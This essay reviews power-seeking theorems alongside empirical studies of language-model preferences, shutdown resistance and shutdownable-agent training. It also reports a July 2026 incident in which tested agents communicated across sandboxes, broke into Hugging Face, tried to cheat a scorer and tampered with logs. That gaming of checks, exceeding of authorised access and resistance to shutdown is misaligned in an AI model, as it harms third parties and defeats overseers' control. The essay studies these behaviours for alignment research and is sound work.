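Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is ½, the model picks x 84% of the time. If one set of curves also predicts choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, the choices fit a single noisy ranking.

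The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing at random would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. The researchers also asked about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes.

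These results bear on transitivity and expected utility, but they are less informative about completeness. Mazeika and colleagues take the more decisive choices of larger models as a sign of growing completeness. When a model has no clear preference, it often picks the same letter regardless of the order of the options, so averaging over both orders gives a 50–50 split. Averaging improved the fit, so they conclude that this habit expresses indifference. But a model with a preferential gap, like the person choosing between the egg and the album, could give the same answers. To distinguish the two, someone would have to improve one option slightly and ask again.

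The power-seeking theorems assume coherent preferences, whereas the coherence argument predicts them, on the grounds that incoherent agents choose dominated strategies. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble each other, and suggest that this is because the models' training data overlap. If the training data also explain the coherence, the prediction could be right even though the argument for it is wrong.

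### Changing the wording and the format

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes affected their results. They translated and reworded the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options and put the questions after long passages about software. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, stayed highly correlated across these changes.

All these versions still required the model to pick one of two options. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) removed that requirement. A widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering* was that GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries far above lives in others, at roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o about every pair of 11 countries. On a four-point scale without a neutral answer, it again favoured some countries. On a five-point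 scale that included a neutral answer, it chose "No preference" in every comparison.

Mazeika and colleagues noted that the model may deny such preferences if asked outright, and they regard the forced choices as more revealing. That may be right for a system that will have to allocate scarce medicine and can't abstain. But forced choices can't test the completeness assumption in the coherence theorems, because they rule out the answer that would count against it. The neutral answer doesn't settle the matter either, because it could express indifference, a preferential gap, or a trained habit of declining such questions.

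Khan and colleagues also found that less meaningful changes to a question could shift a model's answers. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and reversed the order of the answers or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These shifts were often larger than the typical difference between human answers from different countries. Both sets of results can be right, because these surveys ask about opinions and Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of their options, which can produce a stable ranking even if that ranking predicts individual answers poorly.

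### One noisy ranking or several

Fitting a noisy ranking treats inconsistent answers as random errors. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether that is justified in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The models had to pick the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the American city with more people, and the isotope with the longer half-life.

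Suppose a model picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time. If it has a single ranking and the same kind of random error affects every item, it must pick x over z at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues found that the models broke this rule more often than chance could explain, even when they looked separately at each wording of the question and each order of the items.

Breaking the rule doesn't by itself refute the statistical model that Mazeika and colleagues used, because that model gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose a chooser's estimate of a mystery gift's value varies a lot from one occasion to the next. The chooser might pick the gift over ten dollars 60% of the time and over five dollars 70% of the time, while always picking ten dollars over five. These choices break the rule, but ranking the gift first, ten dollars second and five dollars third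 still matches the majority choice in every pair.

A cycle among the majority choices is stronger evidence, because no single ranking can produce one, even with either kind of error. Chawla and colleagues report such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

They propose that a model's answers come from several rankings, each consistent. Suppose a model answers each question with one of these three rankings, chosen at random:

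- tea, coffee, cocoa
- coffee, cocoa, tea
- cocoa, tea, coffee

It then prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, each two times out of three. Someone who charged it a penny per swap could often get it to trade its way back to the drink it started with, even though every answer came from a consistent ranking.

Several rankings often predicted the answers better than one did, but the models don't necessarily hold several sets of values. For one model, OLMo 3 7B, the best description of its answers about city populations used nearly five rankings. Those questions have correct answers, so the rankings presumably reflect different mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues' results may also look tidier partly because their outcomes were so varied, since choosing between a kayak and an asteroid is easier than ranking 50 jokes.

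Asking for amounts of money is a stricter test than asking for a ranking. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described a traveller's or tenant's preferences to six models and asked for the most that person would pay for various flights, hotels and apartments. Suppose a model's answers are $300 for one hotel and $250 for another, and both cost $200. The traveller should then be indifferent between them if the second hotel became $50 cheaper. When the researchers asked for that figure directly, the answers often didn't match, and asking repeatedly didn't remove the discrepancy. This counts against using a model's answers as a ready-made utility function for a person. It isn't evidence about what the models themselves prefer, because the judgements were about somebody else's preferences.

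### Whether the rankings guide behaviour

The agent in a power-seeking theorem also acts on its reward function in everything it does. Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that AI models act on their utilities in a similar way. They asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum a model would save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But this only compares a model's answers to one question with its answers to another.

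Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the rankings affect how well a model works. They repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices that had not been used to fit them. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told the model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of its own ranking. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

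| Comparison | Share of decided comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try hard against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The other two show that the models could change the quality of their work and that the judges could detect the change.

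The experiment is good evidence that these rankings don't work like the reward function in a theorem, at least for writing tasks with a hypothetical prize. A model could therefore pass every test of coherence and still fail to meet the theorem's assumption. Many of the outcomes were lives saved, so a model that maximised utility might try to win whether the prize was an outcome it ranked high or low, but that doesn't explain the results. If effort had no downside for the model, it would have done its best every time, yet its work improved when it was told to try hard. If effort did have a downside, the model should have worked harder for the outcomes it ranked higher, and it didn't.

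### Testing predictions about power and shutdown

Mazeika and colleagues also tested some predictions about instrumental convergence. They scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI and compared the scores with the models' utilities. The models had a moderate preference for non-coercive power, and this preference didn't change with capability. More capable models tended to be strongly averse to coercive power, though some still favoured it.

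This result doesn't refute the theorems about what most reward functions favour, because nobody drew these models' preferences at random. We would expect it if developers had trained the models to reject coercion, and it gives some support to Thorstad's objection that the theorems leave out the role of designers. However, it shows only which outcomes the models say they prefer, not whether they would use power as a means to something else.

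Another of their experiments comes closer to that. They described 20 situations in which a starting state, such as working hard, makes a good result, such as a promotion, more or less likely. More capable models assigned the starting state a utility closer to what its likely results would justify. When the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely, the utilities no longer matched the likely results. So the models seem to value some things as means, which a goal-directed agent must do, but this doesn't show that they value power as a means to most goals.

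The models' preferences about changes to their own values fit Bostrom's list better. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models favoured such futures less when the original preference was strong. The researchers add that this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

Shutdown tests put an agent in a situation where it can influence whether it is shut down. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to turn any trajectory, the record of an agent's work on a task, into such a test. It cites *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), a study by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish whose main result is its title.

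That result fits the informal argument that a machine can't finish its task once it is off. It also fits a simpler explanation. If a model is instructed both to finish the task and to allow shutdown, it may simply follow the first instruction. Stating plainly that shutdown takes priority would help to separate these explanations. If the model then complies, unclear instructions probably caused its earlier resistance, whereas continued resistance would be much stronger evidence for the prediction. A second test would use a task that the model can complete only by allowing shutdown. The model should then accept shutdown if its goal is to finish the task, but not if its goal is to keep running.

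None of these tests involves counting reward functions. Even if every model resisted shutdown, the cause might be something common to how companies train them. The prediction would then be right for these systems, but the permutation argument wouldn't explain why.

### Training an agent to escape a theorem

Researchers can also use a theorem to decide what to build. Thornley proved a result about agents that can influence whether somebody presses their shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists six assumptions behind it, including transitive preferences, planning backwards from the end of a decision, and not caring about the attempt to influence the button for its own sake. Under all six, an agent that expects to do more good by staying on will prevent shutdown, and one that expects to do better by being off will cause it.

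The result depends on the agent preferring one of the two. Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference between running for a longer and a shorter time, and so no reason to interfere with the button. He and four co-authors pursue this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), which *ShutdownMod* also cites. They aim to train an agent to choose at random between longer and shorter trajectories.

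Random choice isn't enough to show that the training has worked, because an indifferent agent might also choose at random. Suppose an agent collects coins and can make either a short run or a long one. If it is only indifferent between them, adding one coin to the long run will make it choose that run and give it a reason to protect itself from the button. A good test would vary the rewards for each length and check that the choice stays random. It would also check that the agent collects coins efficiently once it has chosen a length, since an agent that wandered aimlessly would pass the first check.

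An agent that passed both checks would have the intended preferences in the tested cases. It might not have them in other cases, which is the same generalisation problem as with the CoinRun agent. For example, an agent might choose at random in training because training rewarded random choices, and still resist when it encounters a shutdown button outside training.

### The attack on Hugging Face

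Some evidence about AI systems comes from unplanned incidents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their visit to OpenAI lasted six days, according to beSpacific (2026), which reposted the start of their report.

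*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unapproved channel, despite running in separate sandboxes meant to isolate them. Within four hours they had a method of cheating that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

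The agents' motive is harder to establish. OpenAI first said that they wanted to steal solutions to the tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. According to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of the report by the company noze, METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. The summary also says that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake, so the agents' records are imperfect evidence about their reasons. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI for restricting the investigators' access. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

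Whichever account of the motive is right, the incident is strong evidence that capable systems can go far beyond what their developers authorised when doing so helps them score well. It also shows directly, without relying on the agents' stated preferences, that they acquired access and information as means to another goal, the kind of behaviour instrumental convergence is about.

The incident isn't evidence that most reward functions favour power. Although 700 of the 1,200 agents joined in, they all came from one company, worked on the same set of tasks and were in contact with each other, so they weren't independent draws from the possible goals. If a few agents had persuaded the rest, the number that joined in would reflect how they communicated more than what each would have done alone. The incident fits the work on reward hacking more closely, since the scorer was a proxy for skill at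 cybersecurity and the agents tried to raise their scores by cheating.

### Thorstad's conversations with GPT-4o

The incident also bears on Thorstad's argument against the fear that AI systems will learn badly mistaken goals. Thorstad asked GPT-4o not only about curing cancer but also about a game that rewards opening chests. In an earlier experiment, a simple agent trained on a game of this kind learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. GPT-4o rejected that strategy, pointing out that the game gave no points for keys. Thorstad infers that such mistakes become less likely as systems become more capable and see a wider range of situations, and he notes that many known examples involve very simple systems.

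GPT-4o was already an old model when Thorstad's paper appeared in June 2026, and he says it was far from the best. A more important problem is that his evidence is a conversation, which is a weak guide to what a system will do when cheating would raise its score. The agents in July were not simple, and hundreds of them attacked another company while trying to cheat a scoring program. At least one called another agent's actions malicious and refused to take part, so these systems were capable of understanding what people would object to. That fits Thorstad's claim that capable systems have such an understanding, but not his suggestion that it makes them much less likely to exploit a badly specified goal.

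The incident doesn't overturn his main conclusion, which is about permanently disempowering humanity, a much larger harm than cheating on a test or breaking into a company. Nor does it show that the power-seeking theorems support a prediction of that harm. But it does make his examples less reassuring. Zhou and Ackerman's results give both sides reason for caution. If a model's stated preference for some lives over others is weak evidence of how it will act, so is its stated refusal to harm people.

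## What precision has done for the debates

One hope behind turning informal arguments into theorems is that it will help people disagree productively. The notes to Turner's interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), for example, present his work on power as a way to judge how likely stories about dangerous AI are. If theorems do help, people should have changed or narrowed their positions in response to specific objections. The power-seeking debate has gone on long enough to check this, although nobody can know how it would have gone without the theorems.

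### Turner and Ngo on optimal policies

Turner and colleagues posted their first theorems online in 2019 and published the paper at a conference in 2021. In an early online exchange, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo told Turner that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. He argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, so it isn't a useful guide to what trained agents do. He said he knew almost nothing about optimal play in StarCraft, but could still say that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, wasn't going to take over the world.

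Turner disagreed because people often train agents with algorithms that provably reach the optimal policy eventually, and because optimal behaviour is easier to theorise about than nearly optimal behaviour. He conceded that the proofs he had in mind cover only simple algorithms that nobody uses for serious tasks. Ngo replied that, in that case, almost no interesting agent has such a guarantee.

Turner then suggested a definition of power that doesn't need optimal policies, in which a given learning algorithm is run on many reward functions and the rewards that the resulting policies collect from a particular state are averaged. Ngo added two objections before leaving the discussion soon afterwards. First, instrumental convergence is about what an agent does after training, when it pursues the goals it has learned. Second, those goals may be very unlike the reward functions people train it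 on. For instance, training might easily produce agents that follow rules and hardly ever produce agents that plan for outcomes.

At this stage Turner narrowed his position only a little. He agreed that the difference between rewards and learned goals was important, but remained highly sceptical that his idealised theory made anyone reason worse.

In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality, the assumption Ngo had attacked, with retargetability. Turner also came to think that the original paper was seriously mistaken to treat reward as the thing a trained agent aims for. The paper now has a footnote about this, which Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results* reproduces. According to the footnote, the paper assumes that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals, which is roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward for winning, and false in others. The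 footnote cites a work from 2022, so Turner must have added it after the conference.

Turner eventually added a note to the old exchange as well, writing that Ngo had been very right and that not listening to him had been a serious error that made Turner's work much less impactful. He still thinks the theorems show something interesting about the values an agent assigns to outcomes when it plans, but not about optimal policies for a reward function.

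This is the clearest change of mind in the debate, and it is mixed evidence for the value of precision. Turner and colleagues had stated the assumption of optimality openly, so Ngo didn't have to uncover it before rejecting it. But Ngo needed no mathematics to reject it, and the mathematics gave Turner a reason to defend it, because he found optimal policies easier to prove things about.

### Gallow, Thorstad and Tarsney

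The philosophers' exchange began in 2024 with Gallow's paper, which narrowed the thesis by arguing that some instrumental goals are convergent but power isn't one of them. That November, Thorstad concluded that it would be a mistake to treat the existing theorems as strong direct support for the argument that AI will disempower humanity. He suggested that others construct theorems that avoid his five objections, or use less formal arguments.

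Tarsney's June 2025 paper, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, in effect responds to the first suggestion. He thought Gallow and Thorstad had shown that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general formalisation of the claim about power, and he tried to supply one. He kept part of the thesis but conceded that no ranking by power can cover every choice and still predict what agents do. He was unsure how much weight to give the wider argument about catastrophe, though he thinks a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will tend to seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

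By June 2026, Thorstad still held the same conclusion but had reduced his objections to three. He had also examined an informal argument made by the writers he had pointed to in 2024 as an alternative to the theorems, and concluded that it fails too. One of those writers is Ngo, in a paper with Bales, so Ngo evidently didn't dismiss the risk despite his low opinion of theorems about optimal policies.

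Thorstad's reference list omits Tarsney's defence, although it includes another Tarsney paper, about deception. Thorstad presumably knew of the defence, because Tarsney thanks him for feedback on earlier versions. The omission matters little to Thorstad's main conclusion, because Tarsney doesn't claim that AI systems will disempower anyone. It matters more to the section "Nothing from nothing", where Thorstad uses Gallow's results to argue that weak assumptions about an agent's desires don't yield troubling kinds of power-seeking. Tarsney had proved results about power from weak assumptions of a different kind. Thorstad could have replied that these results aren't troubling either, but because he doesn't discuss them, readers don't learn that the point is disputed.

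### Something definite to deny

In each of these exchanges, a critic denied an assumption that someone else had written down. A defender could then look for a result that didn't need that assumption.

| Assumption that critics questioned | What a later paper put in its place | What now needs an argument |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's policy is optimal | A retargetable procedure (Turner and Tadepalli) | Changing the reward can change whether the system accepts shutdown |
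| Any permutation of a goal is as good a candidate as the original | A goal from the set that fits the agent's training (Krakovna and Kramar) | Training is equally likely to produce any goal in that set |
| The agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards | Any utilities over final outcomes (*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*) | Ignorance of an agent's goals is a good guide to real agents |

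The last column is progress of a kind, because each entry is narrower than "advanced AI will seek power" and people could look for evidence about it. Krakovna and Kramar also meet both objections Ngo made when he left the discussion, since they consider learned goals in new situations, whether or not they had his comment in mind.

Precise definitions can also reveal that two people are discussing different claims. One online dispute was about an environment in which the agent writes a string of text at each step, and no string rules out any later ones. A reader imagined an agent working there as a salesperson, rewarded for whatever the client pays, and thought its best policy might well involve instrumental goals. The other participant agreed about that reward function, but asked why agents with other rewards should tend to write the same kinds of string. The reader was describing one goal,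 while the theorems are about what most goals have in common, and without a definition of "most" the two might not have noticed the difference.

In another discussion, a participant thought there was somewhat more evidence than before for the claim about the vast majority of goals, but not enough to think that training the systems people actually build would more likely than not robustly reward taking over the world. Thorstad and others have pressed this distinction between claims about most goals and claims about real systems, and people can accept it whatever they think about the risk.

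The theorems led to Thorstad's view that strong results need substantive assumptions. Bostrom's original argument didn't say how an agent gets its goals, and a reader could suppose that this hardly mattered. Turner and colleagues had to specify which goals they were counting, which made it obvious that their count left out the designers' role in shaping an agent's goals.

### Twenty definitions

The critic who complained that readers need about twenty definitions was pointing out that if only a few people can work through them, the rest have to take somebody's word for what the theorems cover. The reactions to the complaint illustrate this. One participant asked for specifics instead of vague disparagement, and the critic listed cases the theorems don't cover. Another suggested that the critic might be talking past Turner, admitted having no idea about the mathematics, and discussed whether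 the critic's tone was fair.

Other readers had similar trouble. One wrote that they had avoided the 2022 results for too long because they were afraid of the mathematics. Once they started, they quickly asked some of the right questions, such as whether power-seeking agents would disempower humans and how useful language models fit in. Another reader looked in the original paper for the conditions mentioned in its abstract and couldn't find them. Turner apologised, because he had been discussing a much broader version that wasn't online yet, and precise statements were not much help while the two were reading different versions.

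The best evidence for the critic comes from Thorstad's papers. He says in a footnote that he left out the corollary about agents that don't discount future rewards because it would make his paper much more demanding mathematically. But the claim about shutdown depends on that case, and without it he wrongly extends the claim to every discount rate, in both the 2024 and 2026 papers. The mistake favours the side he is arguing against, so bias doesn't explain it. People who only cite the theorem are unlikely to describe its scope more accurately than a careful critic who studied it for two papers.

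Ordinary words in a formal paper can mislead even readers who follow the proofs. Turner and colleagues suggested that a robot crossing a room will tend to avoid breaking a vase, because breaking it strictly reduces the robot's options. A reader objected that a robot whose reward function ignores vases has no reason to avoid breaking one.

Suppose the room can end up with the vase intact or broken, and a robot that leaves it intact now can still break it later. If both endings are worth 1, breaking the vase now and leaving it alone are equally good under every permutation. The theorem still holds, because its "most" allows ties. But most jobs people give a robot don't specify what should happen to vases, and anyone who reads "tends to avoid breaking the vase" in the ordinary sense will expect the robot to be careful.

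### Theorems as a means of persuasion

One participant in these discussions valued the original paper for a different reason. They had often referred researchers at DeepMind to it, because a formal conference paper is a much better reference for reinforcement learning researchers than Omohundro's informal essay on the same idea. They hoped this would help convince the field that alignment is hard and make it easier to coordinate on not building artificial general intelligence.

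Stating the argument in terms of Markov decision processes lets people who work on reinforcement learning check it and say where they think it goes wrong. But the theorems don't show that alignment is hard. A researcher who draws that conclusion from the paper is adding a premise about how well designers can control what a system learns, and that premise should get the same scrutiny as it would in an essay.

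Turner seems to have felt this difficulty himself. He liked the theory and thought the 2022 paper explained concerns about power-seeking to machine-learning researchers better than the original did. But whenever he imagined posting it, he felt that sharing the result would make things worse, because he had come to think the usual worries about utility maximisation were subtly misguided. In March 2024 he wrote that the alignment field rests partly on confused ideas, and that some policy proposals in Washington seemed to rest on unsound arguments.

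Some people still refer to the results as though they had no conditions. In one online exchange, somebody doubted that AI models must pursue a single narrow goal, and a commenter answered that instrumental convergence and the optimality of power-seeking are facts. They are facts about certain formal models, but the first person was questioning whether AI systems resemble those models, so the answer assumes the point in dispute.

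If someone can name a system to which a theorem wouldn't apply, the theorem has probably clarified something for them rather than only impressed them. An engineer who says "this doesn't cover my system, because we trained it to accept shutdown whatever its task" may be wrong about the training, but she knows what to check. Somebody who knows only that a proof exists can't check whether it applies to their system, and has no more reason to worry than the informal argument already gave them.

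### What to write beside a theorem

Turner and colleagues stated many of the limits of their results, and Turner grew tired of requests for more caveats. He told one reader that he had already hedged his claims more carefully than those in most other work he could recall, and that he would add more caveats only for specific, blatant oversights. He had a point, because words such as "suggests" and "tends to" weaken a sentence without specifying which cases to exclude.

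A list of known failures is more useful than hedging and often shorter. For the power-seeking theorems, a good list would start with one line each on chance, reversible actions and the discount rate. If Thorstad had seen those lines, he would probably not have made his mistake, and the critic would have had fewer objections.

The bridging premise belongs in the same place. The footnote about rewards and goals states one well, giving a case where the assumption is roughly true and stating that it is false in others. The footnote would have helped more in 2019, before people began to cite the paper as evidence about trained systems. A small worked example where the conclusion fails, such as the two doors with a coin, would show readers who can't follow the proof why the conditions are needed.

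Later writers can say which objections they answer and which they don't, as Tarsney does at the end of his paper. Critics, in turn, should discuss the best reply they know of. When somebody finds an error, the correction should appear where people will look for the theorem. The note on Wentworth and Lorell's post about deterministic natural latents is a good example, because anyone who opens the post to cite the result will see it.
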